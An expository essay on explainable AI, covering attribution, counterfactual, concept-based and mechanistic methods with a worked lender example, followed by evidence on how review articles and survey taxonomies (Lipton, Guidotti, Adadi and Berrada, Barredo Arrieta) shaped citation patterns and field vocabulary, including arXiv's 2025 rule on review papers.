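# How Survey Taxonomies and Highly Cited Reviews Shaped Research on Explainable AI

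## Explainable AI, its methods and its reviews

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research, and the community of researchers, that tries to make the behaviour and outputs of AI models understandable to people. Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of computation involved. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a widely used image classifier that performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. A list of every operation would be a complete explanation of the label, but it would be too long for anyone to follow. XAI researchers therefore look for explanations that are short enough to understand and still faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model does.

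Different people need different explanations of an AI system. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched an XAI programme in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes its target as an end user who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged activity to investigate. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) adds regulators and developers, who want to find faults and bias. Other people are affected by a system but have no control over it, such as those whose loan applications it turns down. A developer looking for a bug can use a long list of weights that a rejected applicant could not interpret.

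The aim of making AI explain itself predates the present field. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and made some of them able to explain their conclusions. Confalonieri and colleagues recount that doctors using MYCIN, which advised on infections, could enter "why" to move up the chain of rules and see the larger goal behind a step, or "how" to move down it and see how the program had reached a goal. Such features were useful because physicians ignored advice that came without a rationale, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review by Mueller and colleagues. Gunning and Aha judge that the early explanations still fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough to explain it. Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems after the mid-1980s.

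Research on explainable AI revived in the mid-2010s, when the successful systems learned from data and had no readable rules to trace. *Asking Why in AI* (Preece, 2018) credits the revival to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The best-known methods date from those years, and the label caught on slightly later. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports a search of the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" that found one paper in each of 2004, 2005 and 2006, two in 2017, 22 in 2018 and 1,963 in 2024.

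### The main families of methods

Feature attribution scores each input feature for its contribution to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the most popular versions, which needs no access to the model's internals. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME repeatedly deletes random words from it, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In one illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such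 as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) placed LIME and five other methods in a single mathematical class, in which every explanation is the sum of a base value and one number for each feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one member of the class has three properties they considered desirable, including that the sum equals the model's output. For that member, the numbers are Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. The resulting method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. It then averages these changes over every order in which the features could be revealed.

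On images, attribution scores form a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected the model's output. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. Gradients mislead where a model's response has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it alone raised the output. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the real input.

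A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to imitate a complex one, either across all inputs or only near one. LIME also produces a surrogate, a linear formula that imitates the model near one input. Surrogates for a whole model are often decision trees. Gilpin and colleagues, who call surrogates proxy models, describe DeepRED, a method that turns a deep network into a tree. The tree follows the network closely, but it can be very large, and building it takes a lot of time and memory.

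Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues add that several nearby alternatives may be more useful than the single nearest one, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others. The lender can provide these explanations without disclosing how the model works, which matters when the details are trade secrets or the applicant could not understand them.

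Concept-based methods explain a network's output in terms of human concepts rather than pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ask how much a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. Their method, TCAV, uses a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. It records the activations, or internal values, that both sets produce at one layer of the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier gives a direction in activation space that represents "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which shifting the activations slightly in that direction raises the zebra output. Since even a random set of pictures gives some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from one half.

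The methods described so far explain a model after it has been trained, which XAI researchers call post-hoc explanation. The alternative is a model that people can understand from the start, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for such models in medicine and criminal justice, on the ground that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Kim and colleagues had pointed out the drawback that users who already have an accurate, working model would have to give it up.

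Mechanistic work, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it, studies a neural network's inner computations and translates them into algorithms that humans can understand. In this work, "feature" means something the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image, rather than an item of input data. Features and the weights that link them make up circuits, small parts of the network that perform a particular task. A persistent obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to get around this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at once. They hope that each candidate feature has a single meaning.

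### One attribution worked by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula f = 2 × income − 3 × debts, in convenient units. An applicant with income 4 and debts 1 scores 8 − 3 = 5. The average person has income 3 and debts 2, and scores 6 − 6 = 0. For a linear model whose features vary independently, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average:

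- income: 2 × (4 − 3) = +2
- debts: −3 × (1 − 2) = +3

The two contributions sum to 5, the full difference in score between the applicant and the average person. Debts have a negative weight but count in the applicant's favour because this applicant owes less than most.

That result depends on what the applicant is compared with. Many gradient-based programs use a baseline of all zeros instead of the average. The contributions are then 2 × 4 = +8 and −3 × 1 = −3. They still sum to 5, since someone with no income and no debts also scores 0, but the debts now count against the applicant. Both sets of contributions are correct for their own baselines. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them make assumptions of this kind and that researchers should report the assumptions alongside the scores.

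When features are correlated, one must also choose whether a feature gets credit for what it reveals about the others. If people with high incomes tend to have small debts, learning the applicant's income changes the debts one would expect, and a method could give income some of the credit for that change. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the application. For nonlinear models, methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally.

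This arithmetic does not depend on how the model arrives at its score. Sundararajan and colleagues require this property, which they call implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions must be identical. A mechanistic account, however, has to distinguish between such networks. For example, two tiny networks can both compute the lender's formula exactly, each using two hidden units, which are intermediate values between input and output.

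| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | income | income − debts |
| Second hidden unit | debts | debts |
| Output | 2 × first − 3 × second | 2 × first − second |
| Attribution to income and debts | +2, +3 | +2, +3 |
| Score after patching the first unit | 2 | 4 |
| Score after patching the second unit | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows of the table come from activation patching, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as a main technique for finding the internal parts that cause a result. The researcher runs the network on one input and stores its internal values, runs it on a second input, and then repeats the second run with one stored value copied in. Here the stored values come from the run on the applicant, and the second input is the average person, whose score is 0 before patching. The patching results differ between the two networks even though the attributions are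 the same.

Researchers studying a real network are not given the first three rows. A mechanistic account would have to establish what the internal features represent, how the weights connect them, and that interventions on many inputs change the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. Even then, the account could be doubted. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the criticism that patching a component can affect the output even when the component is not a meaningful part of the computation.

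### The size of the literature

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled 5,199 XAI papers up to the end of 2022. Jacovi first collected 3,101 papers whose title and abstract matched at least two of twenty keywords, including "xai", "interpretability", "saliency" and "counterfactual explanation". In a random sample of 100 of these, only one did not belong. Jacovi then added 766 papers from other researchers' hand-curated lists and selected another 648 from the 2,000 papers that this set cited most often. An automatic search of the references and citations of everything collected so far, using the same two-keyword rule, ran until it found nothing new and added 709. A last check removed 25.

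Jacovi warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the field's own vocabulary. The keyword list supports this warning, since it includes feature attribution, saliency and counterfactuals but has no term for circuits or concepts. A paper on the internal workings of networks therefore had to match a general word such as "interpretability" or be selected by hand.

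Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers from the last decade. They worked with a professional librarian to search the Scopus database for papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning". They included preprints and excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English.

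The gap between the two totals is a poor measure of growth because the two searches count different papers. Suh and colleagues would include a paper that mentions transparent AI once in its abstract, but Jacovi's keyword test would exclude it. The reverse may be true of a paper on saliency maps that never uses the field's name. Some of the gap does reflect growth, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search found that yearly papers with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" rose from 934 in 2022 to 1,963 in 2024. The field probably had at least five thousand papers by the end of 2022 and has well over ten thousand now. For comparison, the same database returned 23 papers for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2024, though Kowalska and Kwaśnicka caution that such searches miss much of that work, which often appeared on blogs and forums.

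### Reviews as guides or as records

Few people can read a literature of this size, and many newcomers meet it through a review, a paper that mainly summarises and organises other papers. XAI has an unusual number of reviews. Sarpong and Commey compare their own survey with ten earlier ones, which are only a selection. Most reviews sort the methods into a taxonomy, a scheme of categories such as explanations of one output and explanations of a whole model. Reviewers also have to decide what to cover; Sarpong and Commey, for instance, leave out mechanistic work. Some reviewers have said they wanted to influence later research. Gilpin and colleagues wrote that they hoped to set best practices and begin standardising work on explanation.

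It is hard to tell whether reviews steered XAI research or only recorded where it was already going. Citation totals cannot settle the question, because popular topics attract reviewers, and reviews of popular topics collect citations whether or not anyone acts on them.

The order of events would be better evidence that reviews steered research. If a category or claim first appeared in a review and method papers later adopted it, in the same words or with the same mistakes, the review probably influenced them. The case would be stronger if research changed after a review in ways that research on similar topics without one did not, or if authors who relied on reviews neglected the subjects those reviews omitted while other authors pursued them. Another test is whether researchers followed the reviews' recommendations, as they should have done at least sometimes if reviews steered the field.

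The opposite findings would suggest that reviews record research rather than shape it. Reviewers may have adopted categories already in use, researchers may cite their advice without following it, or shifts in research may follow money, law or new software more closely than they follow any survey. A few facts already support this view. Ribeiro and colleagues were distinguishing local from global explanations in 2016, two years before Gilpin and colleagues published their review. Also in 2016, DARPA sorted the approaches it wanted to fund into three strategies. Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactual explanations in 2017 as outside all earlier taxonomies, yet these had become an active line of research by the time of Confalonieri and colleagues' review.

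These cases do not rule out a narrower influence. Reviewers may have settled which of several existing vocabularies everyone used, and therefore what newcomers thought the subject included, without much affecting which methods researchers invented.

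## How review articles redirect attention in science

Reviewers choose which papers to mention and how to connect them, and later authors may follow those choices. *Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) examines this effect across the sciences using 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. McMahan and McFarland counted as reviews only the 6,495 articles in Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite recognised experts to summarise a topic. They treated many other reviews as ordinary articles, which should make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

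### Three theories of what reviews do

McMahan and McFarland compare three theories. According to the spotlight theory, a review is a neutral summary that brings good work to more readers, so the papers it cites should gain citations. According to the black-box theory, a review presents a topic as settled knowledge. Later authors then cite the review, or nothing at all, instead of the original papers, so those papers should all lose citations to a similar degree.

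McMahan and McFarland argue that a reviewer singles out a few exemplars, papers that come to stand for the whole topic, and tells a story about how they relate. They compare the result to a subway map, which shows the main landmarks and the lines between them but leaves out most of the city. If they are right, most of the papers a review cites should lose citations, a few should gain them, and the pattern of connections between papers should change.

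### Citations before and after a review

In their first test, McMahan and McFarland statistically modeled the citations each paper receives each year. A typical paper's citations peak about five years after publication, but the timing and height vary widely, so the model gives every paper its own curve. They looked for a shift in that curve after an Annual Reviews article cited the paper. They excluded citations from Annual Reviews articles and adjusted for other influences, such as the journal's standing, the subject and the paper's length. Fitting so many curves takes a lot of computing, so they used a sample of 144,097 papers. Other samples gave almost the same results.

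Whatever draws a reviewer to a paper might also explain a later fall in its citations, so McMahan and McFarland added a control they call reviewability. For each review, they found every publication that shared at least one reference with it, and counted how often those publications cited each paper the review had left out. A paper with a high count was close to the topic and could have appeared in the review. The results had the same direction and a similar size with or without this control. However, the control cannot capture everything a reviewer knows, such as a sense that a line of work is nearly finished.

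In simplified form, the part of the model that concerns reviews is:

log(expected citations in a year) = the paper's usual curve + b × log₂(1 + number of reviews so far)

For a first review, the last term equals b, so the review multiplies expected citations by e^b. The average b was −0.119, which gives a multiplier of 0.89, or about 11% fewer citations in every later year. Among papers with at least one review, however, the median multiplier was 0.617, or about 38% fewer citations.

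Both figures come from the same model, but they describe different papers. The 11% is for an average paper in the sample, and fewer than one in ten of the 5.9 million articles were ever cited in an Annual Reviews article. The rest provide no information about the effect of a review and, according to McMahan and McFarland, may pull the estimated average towards zero. The median of 0.617 covers only reviewed papers and accounts for how each paper's characteristics changed its response. A simpler version of the model, in which the response varied only between journals, gave an average b of about −0.40, or a loss of about a third. The median is therefore the better guide to what happened to reviewed papers, though the estimates for individual papers vary widely.

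About 30% of reviewed papers had a multiplier above 1 and could expect to gain citations. Only about 12% of those, or fewer than 4% of all reviewed papers, could expect their citations to more than double. These results are hard to reconcile with the spotlight theory. They are less useful for distinguishing between the other two theories, because both predict a loss on average and the model does not measure where the lost citations went.

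### From many clusters to a few bridging papers

To choose between the remaining theories, McMahan and McFarland used co-citation, which occurs when a third paper cites two papers together. They took the papers in each review's reference list and linked any two that an author had cited together, with a stronger link for each additional author who did so. They drew one network for the seven years before the review and another for the seven years after it.

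Two measures summarise the shape of a network. Path length is the distance between papers along the links, with strong links counting as short steps. Clustering is how often two papers linked to the same third paper are also linked to each other. Before a review, topics tended to consist of several tight clusters connected by a few bridging papers. Afterwards, both path length and clustering fell relative to the networks around other articles. Topics had moved towards a hub with spokes, in which authors cited most papers alongside a few central ones and less often alongside their old neighbours.

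One illustrative case is a 1997 review by Parson and Fisher-Vanden of models that combine climate science with economics and policy. Before the review, papers on atmospheric physics had formed their own tight cluster. Afterwards, authors cited these papers together less often and cited them more often alongside the papers at the new centre.

A young topic might consolidate in this way without a review. McMahan and McFarland therefore paired about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles from other journals whose references formed similar networks. Path length fell 0.11 standard deviations more for the reviews than for their matches, compared with 0.15 more than for articles in general. Clustering fell only 0.07 more than for the matches, compared with 0.21 more than for articles in general, so about two thirds of the original difference in clustering seems to reflect the kind of topic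 that attracts a review.

McMahan and McFarland also repeated the analysis without later papers that cited the review, and found nearly the same changes. They conclude that reviews shape a topic even among authors who do not cite them. Another possibility is that Annual Reviews editors are good at spotting topics that are about to consolidate, and that the matching did not fully account for this.

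The papers that became central were mostly those that had been both well connected and bridging. The centrality of a paper in the top 5% on both measures would be expected to rise by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation after a review. Bridging papers tended to become more central even without an Annual Reviews article, which added only a small further increase. Papers that already had many citations got no such increase. McMahan (2021), in *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?*, adds that another reviewer might have made different papers central, so one author's view of a topic can become the standard one.

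The data fit the exemplars theory better than the black-box theory, since attention shifted towards particular papers instead of declining evenly. But the effects supporting the exemplars theory are small, unlike the large effect that counts against the spotlight theory.

### How large fields settle on a fixed canon

Citations can also concentrate on a few papers without any help from reviewers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. They found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, its most-cited papers take a larger share of the new citations. Electrical and electronic engineering is one example:

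| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Share to the top 1% | Share to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in fields that publish more papers. Chu and Evans compared the order of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order the next, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. The correlation was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for fields with 100,000.

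Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, readers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so authors present their work as an extension of famous papers and cite them. Second, when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete for attention and none gets enough to spread. They compare this to a sandpile. A grain that falls on a still pile can set off a slide across the whole pile, but when grains fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another.

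The few new papers that join the canon of a large field get there quickly. Chu and Evans estimate that a successful paper from 1980 took a median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than a year in a field with 100,000. In the larger field, the paper would be famous before most reviewers could write about it, so a review could only confirm its position.

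Field size may not be the cause of the slowdown. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether fields settle on a canon as they age, and whether a good canon then helps them grow. They find that size has an effect beyond that of time, but say they cannot rule out other explanations.

Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest fields in Chu and Evans's data, but they did not study topics as small as XAI. XAI authors still write for readers and referees in the larger field, who are short of time. If XAI papers keep citing the same few methods, that alone is weak evidence that review articles led them to do so.

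### Why computer scientists write so many surveys

Annual Reviews editors decide who writes a review and when. In computer science, anyone can write one, and authors have reasons to. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) studied almost 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. The proportion of reviews in computer science rose by roughly 4–5% a year, one of the three fastest increases among the 23 fields.

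Citations are one incentive to write reviews. Smyth and Cunningham divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. The median ratio was 0.44 for ordinary articles, 0.66 for narrative reviews, which follow no formal search procedure, and 0.90 for systematic reviews, which follow one. The citation advantage of systematic reviews has shrunk since the 2000s, probably because there are now so many of them, while narrative reviews have gained slightly.

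Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, counted 10,063 computer-science surveys from 2020 to 2024 on arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before peer review. The title compares the surveys to an attack that overloads a website with requests. Lin and colleagues found that a growing number of authors posted more than three surveys in a month with few or no collaborators. They suspect that some of these authors wanted citations or a longer CV, but did not ask them. They also note that few conferences accept surveys, which leaves arXiv as the easy outlet.

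Many of the suspect surveys copied their categories from earlier surveys or from Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues point to several surveys of vision transformers, a type of image model, that divided the subject in much the same way. A taxonomy can therefore spread through surveys even if none of them has much authority. Language models make such copying easier, but they cannot explain the first wave of XAI surveys, such as Gilpin and colleagues' 2018 review, which appeared four years before ChatGPT.

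Few surveys are highly cited. *Tell Me How to Survey* (2021) describes a collection of 9,321 computer-science surveys, of which 17.8% had no citations and 5.3% had more than 500. If surveys influenced XAI research, a small number of them probably had most of the influence.

### arXiv's 2025 rule on review papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer-science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month because language models had made them easy to produce. It described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies" with no real discussion of open problems. The rule was also meant to give volunteer moderators more time for original research.

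arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an existing policy. Its *Policies for specific content types* page has no separate entry for review articles among the kinds of work that it typically accepts. Moderators had nonetheless let some in, when the subject was of interest and they knew the author's work.

One objection is that the rule treats a careful survey and a machine-written one alike until a journal or conference accepts them. Since few conferences take surveys, most authors will have to wait for a journal. Lin and colleagues, writing before the announcement, complained that this wait can last months and leave a survey out of date when it appears. They favoured stricter refereeing, warnings to authors who post many surveys, and online surveys that experts would update with the help of AI.

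Another objection concerns arXiv's purpose. CERN Courier (July 2026) reported that authors now risk a year's suspension if a paper of any kind contains unchecked output from a language model. A critic of that measure, in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, noted that arXiv exists to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality, and that in computer science and AI it is arguably taking over the role of journals and conferences. The same concern applies to the rule on reviews, which makes posting on arXiv depend on approval from a journal or conference.

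Authors can also go elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford's computer scientists to post there the reviews that arXiv now turns away.

### Whether the findings apply to XAI

Unlike Annual Reviews articles, most XAI surveys are uninvited, many began as preprints, and several may cover the same methods in one year. These differences matter because McMahan and McFarland attribute the effect they found to the authority of Annual Reviews, which may come from the journals' reputation or from the standing of the authors they invite. The two researchers found that their comparison articles were mostly ordinary reviews and broad theoretical papers, so the matched analysis measures what an Annual Reviews article adds beyond an ordinary review. XAI surveys resemble the ordinary reviews, and the analysis does not measure the effect of an ordinary review compared with no review.

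The citation losses may also be smaller in XAI. McMahan and McFarland used the Web of Science mainly as a database of journal articles, and in their model, papers lost more citations when a larger share of their references were in it. XAI papers often cite conference papers and preprints, so a smaller share of their references may be in that database.

Having many surveys could concentrate attention on the same papers or scatter it, depending on how much their selections overlap. In small samples of computer-science surveys on similar topics, Lin and colleagues found that less than 40% of references overlapped before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards. If XAI followed that pattern, its early surveys selected quite varied papers and would not all have directed readers to the same exemplars.

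No one appears to have repeated McMahan and McFarland's analysis for XAI or for machine learning as a whole. A researcher could attempt it with Jacovi's collection of XAI papers, a dated list of surveys, and citation data that include conferences and preprints. It would be useful to compare papers published just before a survey's literature search ended with papers published just after. The two groups would be close in age and subject, but only the earlier papers could have been in the survey. If the survey redirected attention, most of the papers it included should receive fewer citations than the later papers, and a few bridging papers should receive more. The researcher would have to account for revised versions of the survey, since authors often add references to a preprint.

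The second half of the test would compare co-citation networks before and after a prominent survey with those of similar XAI topics that had no such survey. It would need to separate the survey's effect from the tendency of bridging papers to become central anyway. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper is probably one of these bridging papers, because it connected several existing methods before most XAI surveys appeared. Timing has also been an obstacle, because McMahan and McFarland's method needs seven years of citations after each review, and the 2018 surveys reached that point only in 2025.

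arXiv's rule may offer a further check. It reduces the supply of new surveys in computer science but leaves other sections of the site, such as statistics, as they were. If surveys help a topic settle on standard references, new topics in computer science should now take longer to do so than they did before, and the same slowdown should not appear in statistics. Surveys that authors post elsewhere would blur the comparison.

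## The categories that became standard

Reviewers have sorted XAI methods in many ways, but most of their schemes share three distinctions: post-hoc or ante-hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific. All three were in circulation by 2016, before the large surveys appeared. The surveys mostly added finer categories, on which they agree much less.

### The three shared distinctions

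Ante-hoc explanation, the alternative to post-hoc explanation, means building a model that people can understand from the start. The lender's formula from the worked example, f = 2 × income − 3 × debts, is ante-hoc because anyone can read its two weights. A model's size matters as well as its type, so users of a decision tree with thousands of branches may still need a post-hoc explanation even though its parts are readable.

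A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. In the lender example, the applicant's scores of +2 for income and +3 for debts are a local explanation, while the formula is a global one. The distinction also applies to ante-hoc models, since a person may be able to trace one decision through a tree that is too large to understand as a whole.

A model-agnostic method works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method relies on the structure of one kind of model. Integrated gradients, for example, needs a model whose gradients it can compute. Reviewers usually draw this distinction only among post-hoc methods.

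Ribeiro and colleagues were already using two of the standard terms, "local" and "model-agnostic", in 2016, when they named their method Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). An influential essay from the same year used the term "post-hoc".

### Lipton's essay of 2016

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton divided the possible meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else the model can tell its users. Transparency came in three forms:

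- **Simulatability:** a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training process, and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

Lipton used these definitions to challenge the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. The claim holds for algorithmic transparency, because mathematicians understand how linear models train. But nobody can simulate a linear model with a huge number of inputs, and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Even a simple weight can mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.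 Lipton added that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

For post-hoc interpretability, Lipton listed four common approaches: text, visualisation, local explanations and explanation by example. These categories overlap because text and visualisation are forms of presentation, "local" describes how much of the model an explanation covers, and an example is a kind of content. Saliency maps, for instance, which Lipton discussed under local explanations, are also visualisations. The overlap mattered little in Lipton's essay, which presented the list as a set of common approaches and described even its main division as "not absolute". Later reviewers used similar lists as the branches of tree-shaped taxonomies.

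Lipton matched decomposability to "intelligibility", a term Lou and colleagues had used in 2012, and took examples of post-hoc methods from existing work. The essay mainly contributed a set of names and a way to arrange them.

### Three surveys from 2018

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that the field had many scattered results and no systematic classification. They proposed one based on the problem each method solves. In the table below, b is an existing opaque model, D is a dataset, x is one record in D, and c is a model that people can understand.

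| Problem | What the researcher starts with | What the researcher looks for | Standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and D | a model c that imitates b as a whole | post-hoc, global |
| Outcome explanation | b, D and x | the reasons for the single output b(x) | post-hoc, local |
| Inspection | b and D | a picture or text showing how b behaves | post-hoc, local or global |
| Transparent box design | D | a model c, trained directly on the data | ante-hoc |

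The first two problems differ in scope, and the last differs from the others because there is no opaque model to explain. The scheme therefore contains two of the standard distinctions under other names. Guidotti and colleagues credited the terms "global" and "local" to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They also observed that most researchers who proposed methods only implied which kind they were offering, so the reviewers often applied the label.

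They recorded the third distinction separately, by noting which type of model each method could explain. This distinction drew on an older division among methods that extract rules from neural networks. As Gilpin and colleagues describe it, "decompositional" methods derive rules from individual neurons, while "pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and look only at its inputs and outputs. Guidotti and colleagues pointed out that a method's original purpose can hide which kind it is. Craven and colleagues presented Trepan in 1996 as a way to turn a neural network into a decision tree, but it only queries the network for answers, so it could do the same for any other model.

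Guidotti and colleagues also sorted methods by eight kinds of explanation, including decision trees, rules, feature importance, saliency masks and sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input. Some of these kinds overlap. For example, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM both show which parts of an input mattered for one output, but Guidotti and colleagues listed Grad-CAM as a saliency mask that explains an outcome and integrated gradients as sensitivity analysis for inspecting a model.

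Gilpin and colleagues discussed this survey in their own review and said that they wanted fewer divisions, based on what a method explains. They proposed three groups:

- **Processing:** why a particular input leads to a particular output. They compare this to tracing the steps of a program as it runs. LIME, decision trees that imitate a network, and saliency maps belong here.
- **Representation:** what information the network contains, which they compare to a program's data structures. This group covers the roles of layers, of single neurons and of directions in activation space, such as those that TCAV uses.
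- **Explanation-producing systems:** networks that their designers built to be easier to explain, for example by training them to write a sentence justifying each answer.

These groups do not match the three standard distinctions well. Explanation-producing systems are roughly ante-hoc, but the difference between processing and representation is not based on scope or model type.

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, September 2018) came closest to the later standard. It classified methods by whether the model is understandable in itself or explained afterwards, whether the explanation is global or local, and how far the method depends on the type of model. Its abstract presents the survey as an entry point for researchers and practitioners. Scinapse, an academic search engine, counted 3,869 citations of it by April 2026. Those citations don't establish that readers took their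 categories from the survey, because other reviews made the same three distinctions.

### The unified framework of 2019

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) set out to create a "complete unified framework" for the field. They covered about 400 works and hoped newcomers would use the article as reference material. It appeared online in October 2019 and in the journal *Information Fusion* the next year.

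Most of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' framework came from earlier reviews. They separated transparent models from post-hoc methods, then divided transparent models into Lipton's three forms, crediting Lipton. Their post-hoc categories included all four of Lipton's: text, visual explanation, local explanation and explanation by example. They added feature relevance and "explanation by simplification", by which they meant surrogate models. Their second taxonomy, for deep learning, used groups such as representation vectors and attention, which are also headings in Gilpin and colleagues' review.

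Barredo Arrieta and colleagues presented one element of their 2020 review as new, a definition of explainability that depends on the audience. Under this definition, an explainable AI gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for a given audience to understand.

A small change of wording shows that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also drew on Guidotti and colleagues. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or "present" something "in understandable terms to a human", and Gilpin and colleagues quote that definition. Guidotti and colleagues replaced "present" with "provide the meaning", and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the altered version. They also repeat, almost word for word, Guidotti and colleagues' description of an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker.

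Other authors matched one reviewer's terms to another's. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) equates Lipton's transparent models with Biran and Cotton's "interpretable models" (2017), and post-hoc explanation with their "prediction interpretation and justification". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates simulatability with Molnar and colleagues' "global holistic" interpretability, and decomposability with their "modular" kind. These matches suggest that several groups had described the same differences, and that it was still unsettled which names would last.

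| Distinction | Early source | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc or ante-hoc | Lipton, as post-hoc or transparent | explaining a black box or designing a transparent box (Guidotti and colleagues); prediction interpretation and justification or interpretable models (Biran and Cotton) |
| Local or global | Ribeiro and colleagues | outcome explanation or model explanation (Guidotti and colleagues) |
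| Model-agnostic or model-specific | research on extracting rules from neural networks, as pedagogical or decompositional | generalisable or not generalisable (Guidotti and colleagues) |

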